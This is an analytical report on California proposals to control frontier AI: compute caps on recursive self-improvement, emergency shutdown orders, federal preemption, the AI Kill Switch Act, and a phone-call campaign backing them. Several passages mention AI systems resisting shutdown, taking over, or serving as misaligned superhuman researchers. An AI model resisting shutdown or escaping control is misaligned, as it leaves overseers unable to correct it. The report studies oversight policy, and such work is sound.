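State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, backed by Attorney General Rob Bonta, would limit the share of computing power that the largest labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It targets the five fastest-moving labs and would require independent verification of monthly safety reports. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill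 to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls the caps "speed limits".

Becker's bill goes well beyond the standby authority that GovOps recommended. It is only partly a response to the report, because Becker announced his "pacing" proposal in October, before GovOps finished its work. Newsom may have meant this bill when he said on December 1 that a legislator's draft "takes some things to the next level".

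A cap on the share of computing power would let labs do more RSI work as they bought more chips. Under a 20 percent cap, a lab with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for RSI, and if it bought another 100,000 it could use 40,000. Officials could correct for this in the quarterly adjustments by lowering the percentage as labs grew. Because the cap would cover only five labs, a sixth could be almost as advanced and face no limit. News reports also differ on whether the proposal is a cap, which would let some of the work continue, or a moratorium, which would stop it. The package may contain both, or KTVU may have used "moratorium" loosely.

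More bills are likely. Newsom said on December 1 that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Wolffe reports that State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

### When could a law take effect?

Under Article IV of the California Constitution, neither a committee nor a full house can act on a new bill in a regular session until the 31st day after its introduction. For a bill introduced on December 7, that is January 7, three days after Newsom leaves office. A house can waive the wait by a three-quarters vote, which takes 60 votes in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate. Without those votes or a special session, Newsom could not have signed any of these bills.

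An ordinary bill needs a majority of each house and normally takes effect the following January 1. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as it becomes law, but it needs two-thirds of each house and a statement of why it is needed immediately for public peace, health or safety.

A special session has no 31-day wait, but legislators may deal only with the subjects the governor names. They must normally still publish a bill's final text 72 hours before voting on it. Only an urgency bill would take effect immediately, although CalMatters reported that passing the legislation in a special session would be enough. Any other law from a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends.

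| Route | Votes needed in each house | Earliest effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill, regular session | Majority: 41 in the Assembly, 21 in the Senate | January 1, 2028 |
| Urgency bill, regular session | Two-thirds: 54 in the Assembly, 27 in the Senate | January 7, 2027, unless both houses waive the wait |
| Ordinary bill, special session called by Becerra | Majority | April 8, 2027 |
| Urgency bill, special session called by Becerra | Two-thirds | January 7, 2027 |

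The special-session dates apply if Becerra opens the session on January 4 and legislators pass the bill and adjourn three days later. Newsom could still call a session himself. If it ran from December 14 to December 17, an urgency law could take effect on December 17 and an ordinary law on March 18.

These are the earliest dates the rules allow, and legislators rarely move that fast on anything complicated. Newsom's special session on oil company profits opened on December 5, 2022. He signed the resulting law on March 28, 2023, and it took effect on June 26, almost seven months after the session began. At that pace, an AI law from a session that opened on January 4 would take effect in late July. That is five months earlier than the ordinary route, and it would not require a two-thirds vote.

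The two-thirds vote is within Democrats' reach. In the legislature elected in 2024, they held 60 of the 80 Assembly seats and 30 of the 40 Senate seats. With the same numbers now, they could lose up to six Assembly votes and three Senate votes and still pass an urgency bill without any Republicans. But they would have to divide their time between AI and other issues. CBS News' *California lawmakers begin new legislative session* (2026) lists affordability and insurance alongside AI as the session's main concerns.

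The proposed surcharge on audit fees may need a two-thirds vote in the legislature, whichever route the plan takes. The state constitution requires that majority to raise a state tax, but not to charge a company for the reasonable cost of regulating it. A court might well call the surcharge a tax, because it would help fund CalCompute, which goes well beyond supervising the companies. Legislators could put the surcharge in a separate bill so that the rest of the plan wouldn't need two-thirds because of it.

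An urgency bill may not create a state office or change the duties of one, and a developer could argue that giving an official the power to shut down AI models does that. An ordinary bill avoids this argument but is open to a referendum. If opponents collect enough signatures within 90 days of a law's enactment, the law is suspended until voters decide, which for a 2027 law would probably be in November 2028. Restaurant companies suspended a California fast-food labor law this way after Newsom signed it in 2022. Large AI companies could easily afford to do the same, though none is known to have threatened it.

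If a law took effect immediately, an official could issue a shutdown order on the first day, but companies could not hire licensed auditors until the state had licensed some. GovOps has until May 1, 2027 just to publish the application criteria for auditors.

### What can Newsom do by executive order?

Newsom can tell the agencies he controls to start drafting rules, recruiting specialists and planning how to receive 48-hour incident reports. A few months of preparation could make a difference. Because the state is a large customer, he could probably also require its agencies to demand stronger safety commitments when they buy AI products.

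Newsom cannot use an ordinary executive order to impose new duties or fines on private companies, or to let officials shut down models without authority from the legislature. Becerra could also cancel the order on his first day in office. When asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, Newsom bristled and said he was doing his job, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

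AVERI's suggestion that the governor use "existing authorities" is more plausible in a real emergency. Under the California Emergency Services Act, a governor who proclaims a state of emergency gains much wider powers, and the act lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes. A governor might try to use it against AI agents that were attacking hospitals. But the act requires conditions of disaster or extreme peril, and it was not written for AI models, so a developer would have a serious argument that it did not apply.

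### The White House

News searches found no White House response to the GovOps report. In September, Trump played down the need for new AI guardrails while some of the industry's best-known leaders were asking for more oversight, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). But his administration is willing to intervene when it sees a reason, as it did in June when it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Its dispute with California may be as much about whether the state or Washington should regulate AI as about whether AI needs regulation.

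In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The next day, the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that "only Congress can establish" a national framework that preempts state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

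Lieu's office was right about the main point, that an executive order does not cancel a state statute by itself. A president can order federal lawyers to sue a state, and an agency can issue rules that override state law if Congress has given it the authority. But California's law would stay in force until a judge blocked it, and the president's disapproval alone would not be legal grounds for doing so.

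The Justice Department could base a challenge on the Constitution, which limits how far one state can burden commerce in the others. A similar argument failed in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise most of those pigs. An emergency shutdown order could be harder to defend, because the pork law covered only sales in California, whereas taking a model offline everywhere would also cut off customers in other states. California could limit an order to users or computers within the state, but agents running in data centers elsewhere would then keep operating.

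### When would federal law override California's?

Congress can preempt state rules by saying so in a statute. If it doesn't, a judge can still find a conflict when a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Federal and state rules can differ without conflicting. If federal law required a developer to report an incident within 15 days and California required a report within 48 hours, the developer could obey both by reporting within 48 hours. But if a federal agency lawfully ordered a developer to keep a model running for the military while California ordered the model taken offline, the developer could not obey both, and the federal order would override California's.

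The main threat to the GovOps plan is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. As introduced, the bill would prevent any state from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers to report incidents, disclose risks or undergo outside audits. Compulsory audits and 48-hour reports, both central to the GovOps plan, clearly fall within those areas. The emergency shutdown order does not obviously fall within any of them, so California might keep its most controversial power but lose the audits that would help officials use it well.

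Trahan has since moved in California's direction. On November 19, the day after Newsom released the GovOps report, she published an outline of a revised bill that would preempt weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. The original bill would have barred states from exceeding the federal rules. A week later, Broadband Breakfast noted that she had not yet published the text of the revised bill. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat from January, would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal rules. However, he accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress has set a "reasonable standard".

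Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and plan a "flood" of AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Giella (2026) reported in Newsweek's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If Trump vetoed a bill that set minimum federal standards, and Democrats refused to pass one that limited how strict state rules could be, no new federal statute would preempt California's.

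### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Lieu also introduced a shutdown bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, the department could order a company to slow a system or shut it down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies.

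The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. An operator at the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so defying an emergency order would cost it far more than complying.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that came just before it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

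Support for the bill crosses party lines. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, called it a common-sense safeguard. He told Newsweek that 81 percent of voters in the group's pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. A poll by an advocacy group is weak evidence of how voters feel about a particular bill, but it may still encourage politicians.

In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a commentary for the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) warned that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". Officials would have to consult others first, so this is an exaggeration, but Rick Findlay also worries about giving officials such a power. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, speaking about kill switches in general, said that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he preferred mandatory monitoring. GovOps's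 plan includes both monitoring and a shutdown power, so legislators do not have to choose between them.

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the term ends on January 3, after which he would have to reintroduce it. In September, the Senate blocked a related proposal, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. If Lieu's bill passed, it would not necessarily displace a California shutdown law. Without a clause overriding state rules, the bill could leave both governments with the power to take a developer's model offline. The developer could satisfy both by complying with whichever ordered a shutdown first.

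## What is the campaign for 23,552 calls, and do its claims hold up?

On November 23, 2026, *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) asked Californians to phone their state legislators in support of the GovOps recommendations. The campaign's goal is 23,552 calls by May 1, 2027. Ben AI Safety is the username of a member of LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

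The campaign's claims hold up only partly. Enacting the recommendations would not by itself delay superintelligence, because GovOps asked for the power to cap automated AI research but advised against using it immediately. The claim that superintelligence will almost certainly not arrive before May 2027 is plausible but too confident. The schedule of calls is an assumed target rather than a forecast from data.

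### What the campaign asks people to do

The post asks Californians to find a "local squad" on an online notice board that lists AI safety groups, and to call their representatives through a website called Let's Not All Die. In the groups, someone who is good at hosting potlucks, writing op-eds or giving talks would meet other people with the same idea, and together they would persuade many more people to call.

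The post seems to have had a small audience on LessWrong. At last check it had no comments and a score of 5, which is based on readers' votes. This is weak evidence about the campaign as a whole, because the groups could be recruiting people who never visit the forum. But searches found no later update or count of calls, so there is no public sign that the campaign reached its first target of 50 calls by December 1.

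AI Special Session is running a separate call drive and says three calls will take about five minutes. Some of its callers will presumably reach the same legislators. The LessWrong post doesn't mention that drive or explain how anyone will count calls, so it is unclear whether calls from that drive would go toward the 23,552.

### The argument in steps

Ben AI Safety makes the case in a few sentences, which amount to this:

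1. The recommendations are strong enough to delay superintelligence meaningfully.
2. Legislators will probably enact them if supporters make 23,552 calls, a figure taken from an online model of messaging campaigns.
3. Superintelligence will almost certainly not arrive before May 2027.
4. The calls might therefore prevent human extinction.

The post concludes that "there are worlds where" the calls prevent extinction, which means only that they could. Even this claim assumes, without saying so, that superintelligence built on the current schedule could kill everyone and that people would use the extra time to make it safer. Many LessWrong readers already believe both of these things, but a legislator's staff may not believe either.

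Even a small chance of preventing extinction could justify the calls. Suppose, with invented figures, that the calls would raise the chance of a law by 10 percentage points, that officials would then have a 50 percent chance of imposing an effective cap in time, and that the delay would have a 1 in 50 chance of preventing extinction. The calls would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone, which would be worth far more than the time a few thousand people spend making them. But if any of the three figures is close to zero, so is the result. The second is the most doubtful, because it depends on what the recommendations contain.

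### Would the recommendations delay superintelligence?

According to the post, the recommendations are "to cap RSI" (recursive self-improvement), but GovOps asked only for standby authority to do so. AI Special Session says officials could use that authority once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe.

Passing every recommendation would therefore leave each lab free to do as much automated research as before. To slow that research, officials would have to conclude that the risk had become material, choose a limit and probably defend it in court. The organizers of AI Special Session want an immediate cap because they think it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear.

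Standby authority could have some effect before anyone used it. A lab that wanted to avoid a cap might hold back, or at least document its research more carefully, but it might also rush to finish its most ambitious work while that was still legal. The other recommendations could slow companies slightly, since audits and containment tests take engineers' time and an emergency shutdown order could interrupt a lab for days. None of them is designed to hold research back for months.

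State Senator Josh Becker's bill, introduced two weeks after the post, fits the campaign's aim much better because it would itself cap the share of computing power that leading labs devote to RSI. Focal News reports that it would also make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. A caller who wants a delay would do better to ask specifically for a cap than for the GovOps recommendations.

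### How a cap might slow research

A lab needs computing power to run the AI systems that do its research and to test those systems' ideas, often by training small experimental models. A cap on the share of computing power would limit both.

If a lab devoted 60 percent of its chips to automated research and the state capped the share at 20 percent, the lab would have a third as much computing power for that work. Progress would probably fall by less than two-thirds, because researchers would drop the least promising experiments first. If research speed rose with the square root of computing power, which is only an assumption, it would fall to about 58 percent of its old level, and a year's progress would take nearly 21 months.

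If each model takes four months to build its successor, three generations take a year. A two-month waiting period before each new model could start work would stretch that to 18 months. The wait would matter more as AI got faster. If a model could build its successor in one month, the same wait would triple the length of the cycle. The cap on computing power, by contrast, would loosen as labs bought more chips, so using both limits makes sense, though the delay would depend on the numbers officials chose.

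### How a cap might fail

A lab close to its limit would have a reason to relabel research as product development. The same experiment might improve a coding assistant for customers and help build the next AI researcher. According to Focal News, the monthly reports in Becker's bill would show how much computing power goes to safety work and how much to making models more capable. The evaluators who verified the reports could catch crude relabeling, but some experiments do serve both purposes.

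More efficient methods, which automated research is partly meant to find, could also undo the effect of a cap. If researchers could run their experiments on a third of the chips, the lab in the example could do as much research with 20 percent of its computing power as it once did with 60 percent.

The work could also leave California. If a law covered only computers in the state, a company could run the same experiments in a Nevada data center without moving any employees. A law that covered any developer doing business in California would be harder to avoid, because the company would have to give up its customers and staff there. But that law would also be easier to challenge in court as a burden on commerce in other states. Neither kind of law would apply to a foreign developer with no business in California.

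Competitors outside the law would limit the delay even if every covered lab obeyed. Suppose a cap set the leading labs back by nine months, and an uncovered rival was four months behind them. The rival would then reach superintelligence first, only four months later than the leading labs would have without the cap. This is the main reason a state cap is a weak substitute for a national or international one, though a four-month delay could still be valuable if people used it well.

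### Is superintelligence unlikely before May 2027?

The post cites *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) for its date. The AI Futures Project published this forecast on November 10. The group forecasts AI progress and earlier wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about how advanced AI might arrive.

The forecast is mainly about two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress by much. The later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. They put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

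Those headline forecasts do not include May 2027. Ben AI Safety calls it the earliest that anyone can reasonably expect TED-AI, and says TED-AI could come up to a year later. The post then treats TED-AI as superintelligence. This makes the claim less likely to be wrong, because an AI that far exceeds the best humans would presumably come no earlier than one that beats them.

Some of Lifland and colleagues' methods support the idea that May would be early. They projected a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI systems' research judgment, and in late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated. Since TED-AI is harder to reach, these results would put it after May.

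Their more detailed model is less reassuring. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the current pace of progress, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. If TED-AI followed before May in one in five of the futures where the superhuman researcher arrived by then, it would have at least a 10 percent chance of arriving before the campaign's deadline, which is hard to reconcile with "almost certainly not". The forecasters got later dates when they also required the model to match the slower pace of May 2026.

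The post's latest date, May 2028, is also doubtful. One method, based on how much companies say AI speeds up their staff, gave mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, which would put TED-AI later than May 2028.

All of these dates could move again soon. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the other forecasters, had given a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group changed its forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues took the estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance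 of that at less than 4 percent. They published quickly and invited corrections. Because one report can move these forecasts by a year or more, they are a poor basis for near certainty about a particular month.

Other forecasters disagree about the timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Six months from mid-November is mid-May, close to the campaign's deadline. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, which could leave years for legislation. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many skeptics.

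Past forecasting errors are a reason to worry more about AI advances arriving earlier than expected than later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. Eighteen months is a short test, and the same people could easily overestimate progress over the next 18. But during the period studied, a forecast of "almost certainly not yet" would often have been wrong.

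### The wrong deadline

Even if the May date is right, it may be the wrong one to plan around, because a cap on RSI is supposed to work before AI systems take over AI research, which would happen earlier than superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that using a misaligned one for RSI would put people in "an extremely bad position". They also think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is far more than California has proposed.

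An ordinary bill passed in the regular session would not take effect until January 2028. According to the campaign's own source, there is a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI will exist by then. The campaign therefore needs an urgency bill or a special session, but the post asks for neither. AI Special Session's demands fit these forecasts better.

### Can the calls double every 15 days?

The post sets monthly targets on the assumption that calls will follow "the first half of an S curve". Growth on such a curve is slow at first, speeds up as each participant recruits others, and levels off when few people are left to recruit.

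| Date | Target total | New calls since the previous target | Average calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2026 | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| January 1, 2027 | 203 | 153 | 5 |
| February 1, 2027 | 818 | 615 | 20 |
| March 1, 2027 | 2,788 | 1,970 | 70 |
| April 1, 2027 | 9,618 | 6,830 | 220 |
| May 1, 2027 | 23,552 | 13,934 | 464 |

The first row counts from November 23, the day of the post. The targets fit a logistic curve, the standard formula for this kind of growth:

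N(t) = 47,104 / (1 + e^(−0.045345t))

N is the total number of calls, and t is the number of days after May 1 (negative for earlier dates). The formula gives all six targets to the nearest call. Its ceiling, 47,104, is exactly twice the goal because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here is May 1.

The table's numbers come from a formula based on a chosen goal of 23,552 calls, a midpoint of May 1 and a starting figure of 50. The formula uses no data on callers' behavior. The table is a plan for what the campaign would need, as the post's "if" indicates, rather than a prediction that 9,618 people will have called by April 1. One person can also make several calls, so the number of callers could be lower than the number of calls.

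To reach 23,552 calls, the total must at first double about every 15 days. If it doubled every 20 days from December 1 and never leveled off, it would reach only about 9,400 by May 1. If it doubled every 30 days, it would reach about 1,600.

The goal may be achievable in a state of about 40 million people. It equals about one call for every 1,700 residents, or 196 for each of the 120 legislators. Every Californian has one Assembly member and one state senator, so 11,776 people could reach the goal by calling both once. If each potluck host persuaded 10 guests to do that, the campaign would need nearly 1,200 potlucks. That is a lot for a campaign with no published count, but established advocacy groups with large mailing lists might manage it.

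The schedule also leaves most of the calls until late, with 59 percent planned for April. On January 4, when Newsom leaves office, the target is about 233 calls, or 1 percent of the goal. If legislators acted quickly in a special session, as other supporters want, they would vote before nearly all of the calls arrived. They would hear from far more callers by waiting until May, but the campaign itself says TED-AI could arrive that month.

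## Do phone calls change how legislators vote?

Phone calls from constituents can change some legislators' votes, at least on bills that get little publicity. In the most relevant experiment, calls raised support for a Michigan bill by about 12 percentage points. The figure of 23,552 calls comes from a rough model, and the model's creator warns against reading it as the number that would probably turn the GovOps recommendations into law. A few extra votes also matter only when the result would otherwise be close.

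### Where 23,552 comes from

In a footnote, Ben AI Safety writes that 23,552 calls are "most likely enough" to pass a law in a state of about 40 million people. The source is a model of messaging campaigns by Michael Dickens on Squiggle Hub, a website for calculations with uncertain numbers. Attempts to open the model in December 2026 failed, so it is unclear which settings produced the figure. Dickens explains his method in a forum post, *Writing Your Representatives*.

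He started with two experiments in which legislators were more likely to vote for a bill if constituents had contacted them about it. To be cautious, he assumed a smaller effect than either experiment had found. He then used records of votes in Congress to estimate how often a shift of a given size would have changed the outcome. He calculated the chance that a single message changes the outcome by multiplying the change in votes per message, the number of legislators, and the chance that each one-point shift in votes changes the outcome.

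For Michigan, Dickens's median estimate was that it takes 17,000 messages to change one outcome, with a 90 percent interval from 6,200 to 130,000. An interval that wide is reasonable for a model based on two experiments about two bills.

The post gives California's figure only as the dollar value of volunteers' time, with a median of $3.1 million, about seven times Michigan's $440,000. If a message costs the same in both states, California would need about 120,000 messages, five times the campaign's goal. Dickens may have revised the model since, or Ben AI Safety may have changed the inputs, as Dickens invites readers to do. Either way, the evidence can't support a figure as exact as 23,552.

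"Most likely enough" is a bigger problem, because each of Dickens's totals is the reciprocal of the chance that one message changes an outcome, not the number of messages needed to pass a bill. By his own example, 19,000 messages would have a 1 percent chance of changing a vote in Congress. On the same reasoning, 23,552 calls would have about a 20 percent chance of changing one in California, or anywhere from 3 to 54 percent if California's interval is also seven times Michigan's. Even if each call had an independent 1 in 23,552 chance of changing the outcome, making all of them would change it only about 63 percent of the time.

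Dickens adds that the model applies only to "normal-sized campaigns" and that nobody can force a bill through by sending enough messages. His estimate is also for one vote, whereas a bill has to get through committees and both houses.

### The two experiments behind the model

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the first experiment with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition asked its supporters to email only one group. Because the groups were random, a difference in votes was unlikely to come from the legislators' existing views. Bergan's results, published in 2009, showed that the emails significantly increased support in two pivotal votes. Dickens puts the increase at 20 percentage points, from an average of three emails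 per legislator.

Three emails may have stood out because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. A California Assembly member represents about 500,000, and a state senator about a million, more than a US House member does.

The Michigan experiment is closer to what the campaign plans. In 2011, a health coalition was supporting a bill to make every school district adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (*Call Your Legislator*, 2014) randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office, spacing the calls evenly over two weeks. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

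More calls had no detectable extra effect. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough. According to Dickens, the effect was somewhat weaker in the 65-call group, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that was chance.

If the same were true in California, 22 calls to each of the 120 legislators, or 2,640 in total, might achieve most of what the campaign's goal of 23,552 would. But legislators with more constituents may need more calls before they notice, and relative to population, the campaign's goal is close to the smallest number of calls tested in Michigan. If every caller phoned both of their legislators and the calls were evenly spread, each Assembly member would get about 147, or one for every 3,400 residents. In the Michigan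 House, 22 calls per member meant one for every 4,100 residents.

Without planning, calls are unlikely to be spread evenly across districts. People who worry about superintelligence probably cluster around San Francisco, so a few legislators there could get hundreds of calls while others get almost none. The campaign would do better to recruit 20 callers in a district that has none than another 200 in Berkeley.

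Bergan expected calls to have less effect on more publicized and polarizing issues. Michigan's anti-bullying bill got little news coverage, whereas AI shutdown powers have been national news. But the parties had no clearly opposed positions on the Michigan bill, and that is still partly true of AI safety, which has produced bipartisan bills in Congress. The Michigan bill's opponents included at least one conservative Christian group and some Republican legislators who saw it as a way to promote gay rights, but none of them had nearly as much money as AI companies could spend against a California bill.

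### Less encouraging studies

Other attempts to influence state legislators have failed. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no significant effect in any.

In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who already knew many of the legislators met them in person to explain bills that would help veterans. The legislators became no more likely to cosponsor the bills. When a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information, support rose by about 4 percentage points. In the other three experiments, each with about 200 legislators, lobbyists for colleges emailed information about education funding and asked for supportive tweets. In the last of these, no legislators tweeted, whether or not the lobbyist had emailed them.

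These results don't contradict the Michigan experiment, because the lobbyists offered expertise rather than evidence of what voters wanted, and the researchers counted cosponsors and tweets rather than votes. Camp and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Yan in which calls from an interest group's employee had no effect, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This supports the campaign's plan to have voters make the calls. But the researchers also point out that party leaders, news coverage, lobbyists and voters cannot all have large, consistent effects on the same legislators, which means most appeals must usually fail.

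In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, Cluverius (2017) surveyed state legislators and found that the volume of messages had no effect on their responsiveness on prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. He argues that 10,000 emails now cost about as much to generate as 100, so a full inbox no longer shows that voters care. A phone call still takes somebody a few minutes, so it is probably a better sign of commitment than an email.

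Researchers also disagree about whether legislators want to know what voters think. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. In *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) concluded from another field experiment that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion.

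Even a legislator who cares about constituents' opinions might discount the campaign's calls, because a campaign recruits only people who support its proposal, while a survey can reveal that a district opposes it. Forty calls in favor of a shutdown law show that 40 people feel strongly, but they are little evidence of what the other 499,960 people in the district think.

### Personal calls and form messages

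Congressional staff say personal messages carry more weight than form messages. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a survey in which 88 percent of staffers said personalized emails influence the lawmakers they work for, though only 19 percent of that group said the emails had a lot of influence. In a 2011 survey summarized by Dickens and conducted by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, staff rated visits highest and personal messages above form messages, though most gave form messages some influence. They rated phone calls slightly below letters and emails. Dickens suspects that staff overstate how much they listen to voters because they would not want to admit ignoring them.

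*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), based on a survey and interviews with 18 senior congressional staffers, reports that offices record calls, emails and letters in databases and count how many people are on each side. When Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, one office sorted its callers and writers into supporters of repeal, people who wanted to keep the law, and people who thought the repeal bill didn't go far enough. But staff tend to discount or ignore mass campaigns that advocacy groups organize online.

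A campaign that sends thousands of people to the same website risks that treatment. *Talking to Congress*, a review on LessWrong, warns that form emails might do more harm than good. In the Michigan experiment, though, a paid firm prompted the callers and told them what to ask for, and the calls still worked. But the firm sent each office a few dozen calls at most. A California office that gets 200 may recognize the script, so callers should probably give their own reasons and mention where they live.

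Most of this evidence comes from Congress, but it may apply better to California than to smaller states because California's legislators have professional staff who answer their phones and districts about as large as those in the US House, or larger.

### Why successful campaigns are a poor guide

The past wins that organizers often cite don't by themselves show that phone calls change votes, because advocacy groups choose which bills to campaign for and may choose ones that were likely to pass anyway.

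Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 bills each have an 80 percent chance of passing, another 50 each have a 10 percent chance, and calls don't change any votes. Advocates campaign for 40 of the likelier bills and 10 of the less likely ones. On average, 33 of those 50 bills would pass, compared with 12 of the 50 that nobody campaigned for. Calls would appear to nearly triple the success rate, although the difference would come entirely from which bills the advocates chose.

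The bias can also make campaigns look less effective than they are. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* compared online testimony on New Hampshire bills with committee votes. The testimony may have had some influence on lesser-known or less partisan bills, but on most bills it seemed to have no effect or possibly a negative one. Testimony might annoy legislators, but bills already in trouble may also have attracted the most testimony.

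*Policy Influence*, a study of how federal agencies write rules, reports little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly make lobbying more successful, perhaps because groups do not choose at random when to campaign. Campaigns may still help indirectly, since members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups mobilized the public, and lobbying coalitions did better when more members of Congress were on their side.

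Random assignment removes this problem within an experiment, but not from the choice of what to study. Bergan needed groups willing to not contact some legislators, and a group that badly needed one more vote would probably have refused. Journals also tend to prefer positive results, so there may be experiments that found no effect and that Dickens could not have included.

### When a few votes matter

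If calls made each of the 80 Assembly members 5 percentage points more likely to vote for an AI bill, the bill would gain four votes on average. That effect is less than half the size of the Michigan one, which seems reasonable for a well-publicized issue. Whether the extra votes changed the outcome would depend on how many the bill already had.

| Yes votes without calls | Yes votes with calls | Ordinary bill (needs 41) | Urgency bill (needs 54) |
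|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | Fails either way | Fails either way |
| 38 | 42 | **Passes because of the calls** | Fails either way |
| 46 | 50 | Passes either way | Fails either way |
| 51 | 55 | Passes either way | **Passes because of the calls** |
| 60 | 64 | Passes either way | Passes either way |

The calls add four votes in every row but change the result in only two. Real legislators also would not all respond equally. Someone already certain to vote yes can't become more likely to, and a firm opponent probably won't, so most of the added votes have to come from undecided legislators.

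Dickens used records of Congress to estimate how often votes are close, but the parties are usually more evenly matched in Congress than in Sacramento. Democrats have a large majority in California's legislature, so an ordinary bill that their leaders support will seldom be decided by four votes, but an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately, might be. Calls to hesitant Democrats would therefore be most useful if legislators tried to pass a shutdown law as an urgency bill.

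Many California bills never reach a full vote because a committee stops them first. Bergan and Cole measured the final vote, so their experiment can't show whether calls help bills get through committee. A committee may have only a dozen or so members, and a caller whose legislator isn't one of them has little direct influence on its decision. Party leaders can also advance or stall a bill, whatever individual members have heard from voters. A few hundred calls from the right districts in the week before a committee votes could matter more than thousands spread over six months.

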